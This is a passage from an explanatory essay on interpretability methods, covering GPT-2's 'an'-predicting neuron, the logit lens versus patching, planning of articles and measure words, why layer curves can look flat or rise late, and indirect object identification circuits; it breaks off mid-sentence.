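In 2023, two researchers at a 48-hour hackathon looked for the mechanism that chooses between "a" and "an" in GPT-2 Large, whose 36 layers they numbered from 0 to 35. Finding a prompt for which GPT-2 ranked "an" first was surprisingly hard, and they gave up on GPT-2 Small. They settled on the prompt "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...", after which GPT-2 Large gives "an" a probability of 64 percent. Without the first sentence, the model ranks other continuations higher, such as "up".

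This case is easy because "apple" is already in the prompt and the first sentence shows that the fruit has the same name as the tree. The model still has to move information about "apple" to the position of "picked" and compute that the word takes "an".

The researchers used the logit lens to plot the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a" after each layer. The logit of "a" was higher until the MLP of layer 31, where the difference jumped in favour of "an". One reader estimated from the plot that layer 31 added about 1.5 logits.

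They then replaced "apple" with "lemon", which made the model predict "a", and patched states from the apple run into the lemon run one layer at a time. They measured how much of the gap in logit difference between the two runs each patch closed. Among the attention blocks, layer 26 stood out, so it seems to carry information about "apple" to "picked". Among the MLPs, layers 0 and 31 stood out. Layer 0's MLP matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, possibly because it extends the embedding, so they concentrated on layer 31.

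Patching the whole MLP of layer 31 closed 49 percent of the gap, and patching only its neuron 892 closed 50 percent. The other neurons in that MLP therefore contributed nothing overall on this prompt, although some may have had effects that cancelled out.

Neuron 892 also predicts "an" in ordinary text. The researchers ran the model on about 10 million tokens and recorded how often "an" was the top prediction at each level of the neuron's activation. The share rose with the activation, reaching 100% at the highest levels. This happens because the neuron's output vector has a much larger dot product with the vector for "an" than with those for nearly all other tokens, so the neuron directly increases the logit of "an" when it is active.

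In the same text, "an" occurred about 12,000 times but was GPT-2's top prediction only about 1,500 times. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-2 predicts "an" too rarely. The count probably exaggerates the problem, because a model that correctly assigned "an" a probability of 30 percent and "a" 70 percent at every article would never rank "an" first.

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) looked for the attention heads that activate neurons of this kind in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Some heads activate a neuron only in particular contexts. For example, one head activates a neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". Setting such a head to zero lowered the predicted token's probability more on prompts where the head was active, though the effect was small. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of when each head is active, but in GPT-2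 Large these scored only 0.575 on average at predicting the head's activity on new prompts, where guessing would score about 0.5. Neuron 892 is the last step in choosing "an", and how the model gets from "apple" to a vowel sound is still an open question.

### Why the lens and the patching disagree

On the layer curve, layer 31 seems to account for the whole switch from "a" to "an", since "a" is ahead before it and "an" is ahead after it. When measured by patching, the layer accounts for only half. The researchers weren't sure why, but suggested that an MLP in layer 33 raises the logit of "a" in the lemon run, and that patching layer 31 does little to change this.

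Some invented numbers for "an" minus "a" show how this would work:

| | Apple prompt | Lemon prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 31's MLP | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Added by layer 31's MLP | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Added by later layers | 0 | −1.0 |
| Final logit difference | +1.0 | −1.0 |

The apple curve rises from −0.5 to its final value of 1.0 entirely at layer 31. Copying that layer's MLP output into the lemon run gives −0.5 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 0, which closes half of the gap of 2. The later layers still subtract 1 because they still receive information about a lemon. Both results can be correct because the curve shows what a layer adds in one run, while patching measures how much of the difference between two runs depends on that layer.

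The researchers suggest that the curve favours "a" before layer 31 because the earlier layers mostly determine that an indefinite article is needed, and "a" is more likely in general. They think the better fit of "an" in this context affects the prediction only at layer 31. This is plausible, but the logit lens can also have a constant bias towards a common token. Plotting the lemon curve next to the apple curve would help. If both are equally negative before layer 31, the preference for "a" has nothing to do with the fruit.

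Another measurement suggests that the model starts building towards neuron 892's activation well before the jump. The researchers compared the state at each layer with the neuron's input weights, which determine what activates it. The state began to move towards activating the neuron at around layer 16, and no single layer was responsible for most of the change. "A" therefore stays ahead on the curve for some fifteen layers while this input builds up. The researchers made the comparison only on the apple prompt, so some of the build-up may reflect the need for any article rather than for "an" specifically.

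The neuron's input weights also point partly in the direction of "an", so the researchers think the neuron may partly amplify an existing preference for "an". A curve can still favour "a" in that case, because the logit of "an" can rise while staying below that of "a".

### Forward and backward planning

Newer studies treat the choice of article as a small case of planning. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines forward planning as forming a representation of a later word at an earlier position, and backward planning as using that representation to choose the words in between. For example, a model plans forward if it represents "elephant" at the end of a question and later writes "elephant" because of it, and plans backward if the same representation makes it write "an" first.

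Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use much the same definition and require causal evidence for both parts. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would be the natural next word for any state, so the representation of "Austin" probably plays no part in choosing "is", as backward planning would require.

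Maar and colleagues used pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart" to test how models choose between "a" and "an". They averaged a model's states at the end of questions whose answer is "eye", and did the same for "heart". They then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages to the state at one position near the end of a new question. The prompt continues with "Answer:", so the model writes the article a few tokens after the intervention. In all 23 models they tested, steering towards a noun that begins with a consonant made the model write "a" more often and "an" less often. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

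But the steering vector is the difference between two averages, so it contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of questions. If the state at the end of a question already encodes that the answer starts with a vowel, or even that "an" is coming, the vector includes this too. It could then change the article even if the noun has no influence on that choice. Ruling this out requires changing only the representation of the noun.

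### Planned nouns in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen come closer to doing so. They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on three tasks:

| Task | What the prompt contains | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| a/an | A description of a profession or object, such as the accountant prompt above | "an", because of "accountant" |
| is/are | A small subtraction, such as four out of five dogs leaving | "is", because one dog remains |
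| el/la | A description in Spanish, such as one of a sea creature with eight tentacles | "el", because of "pulpo" ("octopus") |

The a/an set has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, and a completed example comes before each prompt so that the model answers with an article. Since 353 of the answers take "a", always choosing "a" would be right 77 percent of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen report the two articles separately. Every model got more than 80 percent of the "a" cases right. On the "an" cases, the two smallest models always answered "a", and accuracy rose through the 4B and 8B models to more than 80 percent for the 14B model.

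The results of Maar and colleagues, who found an effect even in models with 1 billion parameters, seem to conflict with this because they used a less strict test. They measured whether steering makes an article more frequent, so a rise from 5 to 15 percent would count, while Hanna and Ameisen require "an" to be more likely than "a".

On the is/are task, the models with at least 8 billion parameters were always right, while smaller ones mostly failed when the answer was "is". The failures don't seem to come from bad arithmetic. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, the smaller models still gave the correct number, as in "there are 1 dog". So they can do the subtraction, but they may do it only after processing the verb, which would be too late to help them choose between "is" and "are".

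To see what the models represent before they write the article, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. A transcoder reproduces an MLP's output with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. On the accountant prompt, features for "accountant" are active in the 14B model at the word "is", before it writes the article. These features activate others that promote "an". The "accountant" features respond to the word in general and are not specific to planning.

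For the whole dataset, they used a rule to find the planning features. A feature had to be active at the last position and either promote the expected noun (or its first letters) or have that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activate it most. They then intervened in two ways:

- On prompts that a model got right, they set the planning features to zero. This lowered the probability of the correct article, but only when the article was "an".
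- On prompts that a model got wrong, they multiplied the features by five. This greatly raised the probability of "an" where it was correct, including in the 4B and 8B models.

Multiplying randomly chosen features by five didn't help, so the improvement depends on the noun's features in particular. This is good evidence that the representation of the noun influences the choice of article.

The lack of an effect on "a" fits the idea that "a" is a default the noun has to override. It may also be partly due to measuring probabilities, which hardly change if the probability of "a" is already close to 1.

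The 4B and 8B models seem to have the same mechanism but don't always activate it. They have far fewer active planning features on the "an" prompts they get wrong than on those they get right. The two smallest models rarely have any, and the 14B model has many in both cases.

### What the article curve leaves out

A planning feature could favour "an" directly, if the vector it adds to the residual stream points towards "an" in the unembedding matrix. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features fixed, which blocks any effect through later features. Setting the planning features to zero did less harm than when later features could change, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the influence of "accountant" on the article therefore passes through later features that promote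 "an".

A logit-lens curve of "an" minus "a" could stay nearly flat even after the model represents the noun that will decide the article. For example, if the "accountant" features became active at layer 20 and the features for "an" at layer 30, the curve would hardly move until layer 30. These layer numbers are invented, since Hanna and Ameisen did not plot such a curve, but the weak direct effects make this shape likely.

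Information about the noun may also be at another token position. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, Maar and colleagues found that one attention head in layer 39 seemed particularly important for question answering, followed by the final MLPs. If that head brings in the answer from the end of the question, a curve drawn at the position before the article could stay flat for nearly the whole network while the answer is available a few tokens earlier.

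One way to look for the noun is to plot its score next to the article curve. The logit lens may miss it, since "accountant" is a poor next token after "is". The Jacobian lens is better suited because it also counts effects on later tokens. In its readouts, "accountant" might rank high in the middle of the network, with "an" replacing it near the end. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar shift from concepts to the next token.

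Finding the noun early would still not prove that it influences the article. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. In some models, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. But replacing all the states at that position with those from another prompt made the model switch to the other prompt's animal less than 10 percent of the time.

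Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses when it writes rhyming couplets. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a probe at the line break could predict the word that would end the next line. They then patched in the state from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 produced the other rhyme 63 percent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, and the rhyme depended instead on the state at the last word of the first line.

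### Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

The Spanish results are much weaker. Hanna and Ameisen used 411 nouns with descriptions in Spanish; 223 of the nouns take "el" and 188 take "la". The models usually got "el" right. Larger models did better on "la", but none got more than 60 percent of those cases right. Setting the planning features to zero or multiplying them had little effect on the article.

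Hanna and Ameisen think this is mainly because few planning features were active. The ones they found respond to English words such as "octopus", which have no grammatical gender, so these features can't determine the article by themselves. Spanish has two common words for a computer, the masculine "ordenador" and the feminine "computadora", so a model that represents only the concept still has to choose a noun and retrieve its gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 may not be good enough at languages other than English and Chinese. A transcoder can also miss features that the model has, so the model may still have represented the noun in another form.

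Another weakness of the octopus prompt is that it begins with "El animal", so a model could get "el" right by repeating that article, without representing "pulpo". A description that begins with "El animal" but calls for "la ballena" ("the whale") would distinguish between the two explanations.

Chinese requires a similar choice, because a measure word goes between a number and a noun, a little like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The measure word depends on the noun, and horses, birds and paintings each take a different one. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that stop just before the measure word and found features for the coming noun, such as "bird" or "painting". Features that promote measure words in general were common, but features for a particular one were often missing.

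They then weakened the noun features of one sentence and strengthened those of another. The models switched to the other sentence's measure word in 20 to 52 percent of cases, and larger models generally switched more often. Blocking indirect effects roughly halved the success rate, so part of the influence passes through later steps, even where the transcoders show no feature for them. The rest is direct, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. These percentages are rough because they come from only ten sentences, some of which allow more than one measure word.

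### Noun phrases as single units

A rival explanation for the English results involves no planning. A model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word made of more than one token, so producing "an" would be like producing the first piece of any long word.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also choose "is" correctly in "there is 1 dog left", a phrase they are much less likely to have stored as a unit. This is a reasonable answer for is/are, but articles could still work differently, especially since Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models don't use one general mechanism for all planning tasks.

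Their other results offer some evidence on whether the models treat an article and its noun as a single unit. When they supplied the wrong article, as in "a accountant", the best models still wrote the expected noun 30 to 40 percent of the time. That is well below their accuracy with the correct article, as we would expect if the phrase were a single unit, but it is high enough to show that the noun isn't completely tied to its article. When they strengthened planning features in the middle of unrelated children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, which is also hard to explain if the article is part of the word.

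Adjectives would provide a stricter test. In a context that calls for "an experienced bookkeeper", a model that has stored "a bookkeeper" as a unit should lean towards "a", whereas a model that first works out the word after the article should choose "an".

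## What a flat curve can mean

Suppose that the curve of "la" minus "le" stays near zero for the first 20 layers of a 32-layer model and then climbs. It is tempting to conclude that the model hadn't chosen an article before layer 20. Such curves are common. Barez and colleagues describe tasks on which the readout stays spread over many tokens through the early and middle layers and settles on one token only in the last few. But the conclusion depends on several premises:

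1. If the model had chosen by layer 20, some state at that layer would contain information that settles the choice.
2. That information would be at the token position that the curve covers.
3. It would lie along the one direction that the lens uses to compare "la" with "le".
4. The components that write along this direction would not cancel each other out.
5. A model without a preference would give a reading of zero, so any preference would move the curve away from zero.

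Premise 1 is hard to dispute, but the others often fail. The curve plots $d \cdot h_\ell / s$ at a single position. In Gemma-3-4B, whose states have 2,560 numbers, it doesn't measure the 2,559 perpendicular directions at that position or anything at other positions. The curve must also plot a logit difference, because a growing preference may not be visible after the softmax, and it must not average over prompts with opposite correct answers.

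### The model has not computed the answer yet

Sometimes the simple reading is right. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B sums of three numbers, such as 42 + 20 + 15, to answer in the next token. To find out how late the model can start combining the numbers, they replaced each state after the first few layers with the average state at that position across other sums, which had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. The state at "20" then still contains the number 20 and the fact that the task is addition, but no information about 42.

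The model's accuracy stayed high when they did this for up to 15 of its 32 layers and collapsed at 16. They then let only the last token read from the other positions, and only in two layers. The model still solved 99.5 percent of the sums it had solved before.

The averages remove every combination of the numbers at every position, so the output can't depend on a partial sum such as 62 stored at "20". The intact model may still compute one early without depending on it. But if a curve for the answer is flat in those layers, it isn't missing a result that the output depends on.

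A lens alone can't establish that a model hasn't yet worked out an answer. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B-it to reason step by step through puzzles about ordering objects. Before the written reasoning began, the logit lens ranked the right answer first in 7 percent of cases and the Jacobian lens in 5 percent. A wrong answer ranked first more often. The model probably works out the order as it writes, but the results would look the same if it had already stored the order in a form that neither lens can decode.

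### The information is at another position

The same study gives a clear example of information at another position. After "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly answers "Austin". Across 25 such questions, the Jacobian lens typically ranks the state among its top five tokens at the city's name from layer 7 of 34. At the last position, the state typically appears at layer 23 and the capital at layer 27. A curve of "Austin" minus "Sacramento" at the last position could therefore be flat for two-thirds of the network while "Texas" is readable one token earlier.

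To find out which position matters, Zahedi and colleagues copied one state at a time from the same question about Oakland. Copying the state at the city's name changed the answer through layer 24 but not after. Copying the state at the last position changed the answer only from layer 25 on.

This test can mislead in early layers, because the hidden state at "Dallas" contains the word itself from the start. Copying in the hidden state from "Oakland" at layer 1 practically changes the question, so the answer would change even if the model had worked out nothing about Texas. A narrower edit, which Zahedi and colleagues made at layer 21, avoids this problem. They swapped only "Texas" for "California" along the Jacobian lens's directions, and the model named the new state's capital in 92 percent of 40 pairs. Swapping the cities the same way worked in only 65 percent. By layer 21, then, the model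 had information about the U.S. state at the city's name and used it from there.

Two models can do the same task but hold their intermediate results at different token positions. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied two small transformers that run the same three layers repeatedly to follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next. One keeps the current entity at the final token, where the logit lens recovers it every time. The other passes it along the relation tokens in the middle of the prompt, so a curve for the final token would miss the intermediate steps.

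Information can also be spread over many positions, so a search that tests one position at a time can miss it. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave Qwen3-235B filler tokens before its answer and found that animal names helped it more than Fibonacci numbers. Copying the state of a single filler token from the animal run into the Fibonacci run recovered almost none of the difference, but copying the filler states together, at layers 0 to 30, recovered over 90 percent.

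### The lens does not read the direction

In the two-number example, the logit lens gave 0 because the preference lay along a direction that only a later layer converted into an output direction. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, measured how much information about an answer real models hold outside the output directions. The experiment used 2,256 facts, such as a person's country of citizenship, with 62 possible answers. For each answer, Rana averaged the states at the last position, then checked whether a new question's state lay nearest the average for the answer the model gave.

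At 90 percent of the depth of Llama-3.1-8B, this method identified the answer 94 percent of the time. Rana then removed from every state its components along the unembedding vectors of all 62 answers, and the method's accuracy was still 94 percent. The logit lens scores the answers along these same directions, apart from the learned scale in the final normalization, so the removal would have left little information for it to use.

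Sometimes a different lens reveals information that the first one missed. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* follows a model as it completes a phrase about the "best of times" with "worst". With the logit lens, everything before layers 9 to 11 looks like noise, but the tuned lens shows the relevant steps six layers earlier.

But a second lens doesn't always help. Zahedi and colleagues also used prompts that ask for the opposite of a word. When they copied the whole state of a new word from another prompt, the model gave the new word's opposite 80 percent of the time. When they instead swapped the original and new words along either lens's directions, it did so at most 7 percent of the time. So the state contained the word, but mostly outside both lenses' directions. For "comfortable", the Jacobian lens shows formatting tokens through layer 12 and has the word among its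 top five only from layer 23, when later positions have already collected the information. Results tended to be worst for words with many meanings, perhaps because the lens averages over contexts in which those words have different effects.

### The R-lens

The Jacobian lens often gives noise in early layers, so a flat early curve may be the lens's fault. The R-lens, introduced in 2026, is an attempt to fix this. It keeps the model's forward pass and the Jacobian lens's formula but changes the backward pass that computes the matrix. The changes come from *RelP* (2025), a method for finding circuits:

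- In each normalization of the residual stream, treat the divisor as a constant, although it depends on the state.
- The MLP's nonlinear function multiplies its input $z$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $z$. Treat this factor as a constant too.
- Where the MLP multiplies two branches together, halve the derivative through each branch.

For example, the function multiplies an input of −2 by about 0.12, which gives −0.24. The ordinary derivative at that point is −0.09, and multiplying it by the input gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. The R-lens uses 0.12 as the slope, so it gives the actual output. The rule for products corrects a similar error. If the branches have values 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each ordinary derivative by its branch's value and adding the results gives 12, so the rule halves it. The ordinary derivative is right for a very small change,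 but a lens applies it to the whole state, and the errors can build up over dozens of layers.

The release page, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, provides matched pairs of lenses for eight models with between 4 billion and about 280 billion parameters. The developers fitted each lens on 25 prompts. They tested whether an unstated concept was among a lens's top ten tokens, and averaged the results over layers and five kinds of prompt. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. It did better in all the others, and its advantage grew with model size, up to the largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Part of the gain in DeepSeek-V4-Flash may come from tuning, because the developers compared several versions of the rules for this model and kept the best.

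On some prompts, the R-lens shows a concept many layers before the Jacobian lens does. In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at "sushi" from layer 2, while the Jacobian lens doesn't until layer 14. At "Jordan" in a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens shows "basketball" at layer 4, and the Jacobian lens shows it at layer 20. The Jacobian lens can also miss a concept altogether. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranks "against" first at layer 4, but the Jacobian lens never shows it at that token. At "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranks it below 1,000th.

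A flat Jacobian-lens curve for "Japan" through layer 13 would therefore be misleading. It's less clear that "Japan" at layer 2 is already a step towards the answer, because the word "sushi" is associated with Japan whatever the question is.

The developers partly address this with ablation tests on 30 two-step questions. They removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the states at the second-to-last position. Removing the R-lens's direction at all layers lowered accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's or the logit lens's. The same was true for the first half of the layers alone, except in the two smaller mixture-of-experts models. Removing random parts of the state of the same size would show how much of the accuracy loss came from general damage.

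They also trained probes to tell apart ten concepts of one kind, such as ten famous athletes. They used the first layer where a probe reached at least 99 percent accuracy as a rough guide to how early a lens could find a concept. The R-lens found concepts much closer to that layer than the Jacobian lens did, and it found landmarks even earlier than the probe. But a probe can tell ten athletes apart by their names, so its success doesn't mean that the model has already retrieved their sports.

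### A direction that turns from layer to layer

The direction that best encodes a concept can change gradually with depth. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, studied this for "he" and "she" in the 28-layer model GPT-J. He used pairs of prompts such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", copied only the part of the state along one direction from one prompt to the other, and measured how far the output shifted toward that of the first prompt. The direction between "she" and "he" in the unembedding matrix, which the logit lens uses, worked on simple sentences at the last layer but failed in the middle of the network.

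For each of five layers, Fabien then searched for the direction that made the copying work best. The directions found in the middle layers also worked on harder sentences and on French ones. The directions seem to rotate continuously through the network, and directions for layers about 15 apart can have a cosine similarity below 0.5.

Even a slow turn can produce a misleading curve. Suppose a model holds a constant preference of 4 for "she", but the direction that stores it turns by 4 degrees per layer until it lines up with the unembedding direction at the end. Twenty-two layers before the end, the two directions are 88 degrees apart and the logit lens gives 0.14. Fifteen layers before the end, they are 60 degrees apart and it gives 2. By the end the curve has risen to 4, although the preference never changed.

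Fabien later became less confident in the search method, which did much worse on automatically generated sentences. Removing the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on benchmarks. But the drift also appears with other methods and concepts. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90 between a concept's vectors at adjacent layers, and control vectors for made-up concepts drifted just as much. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed concepts through the layers in which they take shape and found an average similarity of only 0.285 between each concept's first and last directions.

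Many concepts share much of this drift. The paper on concept vectors fitted one linear map between two layers on three-quarters of its concepts and tested it on the rest. For layers four apart, the map's predictions had a similarity of 0.79 to 0.91 to the new concepts' actual vectors, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 when the vectors were left unchanged. The tuned lens's matrices should therefore be able to correct much of the drift.

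### Components cancel each other out

A curve can also stay flat because components push in opposite directions, as some of the pronoun heads in GPT-2 Small do. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies a simple case, a one-layer model with two attention heads that has to choose between two names. One head raises the scores of both names, while the other raises the right name's score and lowers the wrong one's. If each effect has a size of 3, the right name's score rises by 6, but the wrong name's score gains 3 from one head and loses 3 from the other, so its curve is flat.

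In larger models, whole layers partly undo each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the cosine similarity between the two averaged about −0.2. If both additions have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. On average, layers further apart don't oppose each other this way, and the pattern is absent in GPT-2 and Phi.

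The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, where curves are often flat. Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. But they measured similarity between whole vectors, which doesn't show that the layers cancel each other along the direction from "le" to "la" in particular.

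Direct logit attribution can measure how much each head and MLP adds along that direction. If nothing relevant has happened yet, each contribution should be about the same on prompts that call for "la" as on matched prompts that call for "le". If components are cancelling, some contributions will be large, have opposite signs and change with the prompt. In that case the net preference is still zero, so the model hasn't settled on an article, but it has already begun to process information relevant to the choice.

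Removing one of the opposing components should then move the curve, but other components may compensate. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the score of a token the model is already predicting. If researchers remove the first head, L10H7, the token's score is still high at the second head, L11H10, which then suppresses it more strongly. They have to hold the second head's output at its original value to see what the first head does.

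### A constant offset hides the signal

Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, gave Gemma-2-9b-it yes-or-no questions whose answers depend on an earlier cue, and mixed in unrelated sentences as distractions. In one example, the speaker has a fishing rod and sees a bank, and the model is asked whether the bank is a geographical feature. They used the logit lens to plot the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" at the last position.

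The curve favours "no" in the first half of the layers and "yes" in the second half. From about layer 20 to layer 30 or beyond, it is positive whatever the model ends up answering, and differs only in being higher when the answer will be "yes". Anyone who looked only at the sign would conclude that the model decides in the last several layers.

Subtracting the curves for opposite answers removes the offset, as it does with GPT-2 Small's constant bias towards one name. If the offset is 3 and the answer adds or subtracts 1, the readings are 4 and 2. Both are positive, but the difference between them comes only from the answer.

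Lepori and colleagues similarly took the questions whose correct answer is "yes" and subtracted the average curve for those the model got wrong from the average for those it got right. They did the same for the "no" questions. The difference is near zero until the middle of the network and clearly visible by about layer 20 of 42.

A causal test points to a similar depth. Blocking attention to the cue for five layers at a time lowered accuracy in the early layers but stopped affecting it about halfway through the network. The subtraction compares different questions, so part of the difference may reflect whatever makes some of them harder. Asking the same question after two different cues would avoid that.

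### A probe can succeed where the model uses nothing

If the lens shows nothing, researchers can train a probe on the same states. But if the probe predicts the coming article at layer 8, concluding that the model had decided by then would be the opposite mistake.

The probe may have memorized the answers from its training examples, such as that "table" is feminine in French. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control task, which assigns a random label to each word. If the probe learns the random labels just as well, its accuracy on gender is weak evidence about the model. Testing the probe on new nouns also helps detect memorization.

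Even a sound probe may find information that has no effect on the output at that point. In Rana's experiment, the answer became much easier to identify at one layer, between 47 and 71 percent of the way through the network. At the layer before that jump, the method already identified 28 to 35 percent of the answers, compared with 6 to 8 percent after shuffling. Rana then took questions the model got wrong and shifted their states from the wrong answer's average towards the right one's. This corrected at most 1 percent of the answers when done before the jump, but 83 to 97 percent when done at 90 percent of the depth. In Llama-3.2-1B, much larger early shifts did no better than random ones. Rana suggests, but has not tested, that the answer arrives from another position at the jump and overwrites whatever was there.

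A probe can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse-autoencoder features. Only about 12 percent of the features the probe weighted most were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing these shared features changed the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed it on 6 percent, and removing random features changed it on 1 percent.

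Models may often encode information that they fail to use. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied errors by two models that answer questions about images, such as calling a red traffic light green. They searched for the right answer in the logit-lens rankings at the image's token positions, and found the necessary evidence in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's.

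Since probes make mistakes, they also derived a lower bound on the true share,

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing after blurring})} ,$$

where both probabilities refer to questions that the model got wrong. If the probe finds nothing in 20 percent of the errors, and in 80 percent once the relevant object is blurred, the evidence was present in at least 75 percent. The bound assumes that the probe comes up empty at least as often when the evidence is really missing as it does on blurred images. For the two models, it gives 77.5 and 61.0 percent.

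Failed edits also need careful interpretation. "Texas" is readable at the last position of the Dallas prompt from layer 23, but swapping in another U.S. state there produced the new capital in at most 8 percent of pairs. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't use "Texas" at that position. But the edit may have failed because the Jacobian lens's directions were generally poor at steering the last position until the upper layers. Copying the whole hidden state from a matched prompt is a stronger test. If the output still doesn't change, the model probably doesn't depend on anything in that hidden state that differs between the prompts, unless it has a second copy elsewhere.

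### Tests that separate the explanations

Several of these explanations can apply to the same curve. Subtracting matched prompts and splitting the curve by component take little compute, so they are sensible first steps. The other tests require changing the model's states and running the remaining layers.

| Explanation | What one would observe | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The model has not computed the information | No lens or probe finds the choice at any position | Replace early states with averages that keep only each position's own token; the output stays the same |
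| The information is at another position | A lens or probe finds it at an earlier token | Exchange that information at the earlier token, then copy the whole state at the last position; only the first changes the output |
| The lens does not read the direction | Another lens or a probe separates matched prompts at the same position | Copy the whole state, then only its part along the lens's direction; only the first has much effect |
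| Components cancel | Attribution shows large contributions with opposite signs that vary with the prompt | Remove one component and hold later ones fixed; the curve moves |
| An offset hides the signal | Curves for opposite answers have the same sign but different heights | Subtract the curves of matched prompts; a difference appears before the signs separate |
| A probe finds information that the model does not use | The probe succeeds on new examples and fails on random labels | Copy the whole state from a matched prompt, at several positions if necessary; the output stays the same |

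## What a late rise says about a circuit

A flat stretch of a layer curve often ends in a sharp rise, within one or two late layers. It's natural to conclude that the circuit behind the choice is in those layers. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The rise is a real change of preference.
2. The components in that layer wrote it.
3. They made the choice and did not merely pass on an earlier one.
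4. The model's behaviour depends on them.

In the best-studied case, the first two premises hold, the third is false, and the usual test of the fourth gives a misleading answer.

### A choice between two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. They called the task indirect object identification. A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Over 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was higher 99.3 percent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses this small, old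 model and this task as a test case.

The TransformerLens curve described earlier comes from this task. It is flat until layer 7, jumps at the attention block of layer 9 and then falls a little.

The rise satisfies the first premise, because at layer 9 the state does move along the direction that separates the two names. The curve plots logit differences, so the softmax can't have produced the jump. Each difference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, averaged over pairs of prompts with the names swapped, which cancels any constant bias towards "John". The curve also uses the same divisor throughout, so neither a growing state nor the neurons that regulate confidence can rescale the jump.

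### The heads that write the name

Within layer 9, direct logit attribution gives most of the credit to heads L9H6 and L9H9. Wang and colleagues checked such credit with a method they introduced, path patching. To measure a head's direct effect on the output, they

1. run the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, and save the activations;
2. run the original again with that head's output taken from the other sentence and every other head held at its original output;
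3. measure how much the final logit difference changes.

Because the other heads can't respond, the change reaches the output only through the residual stream and the MLPs. Replacing L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 in this way caused a large drop. These heads attend from the last position to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy it. To test the copying, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

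L10H7 and L11H10 also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, which explains why the curve falls after layer 9. Wang and colleagues guessed that these "negative name movers" keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

So attribution found the right heads here. It also worked in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the correct completion is a number above 32. The logit-lens results for individual neurons matched their direct effects, as measured by path patching, except in magnitude.

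### When a rise comes from erasing something

Attribution treats whatever a component writes as if it stayed in the residual stream until the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head whose output mostly disappears halfway. They studied GELU-4L, a model with four layers numbered 0 to 3. To measure how much of a head's output $b$ is present in a later state $a$, they used

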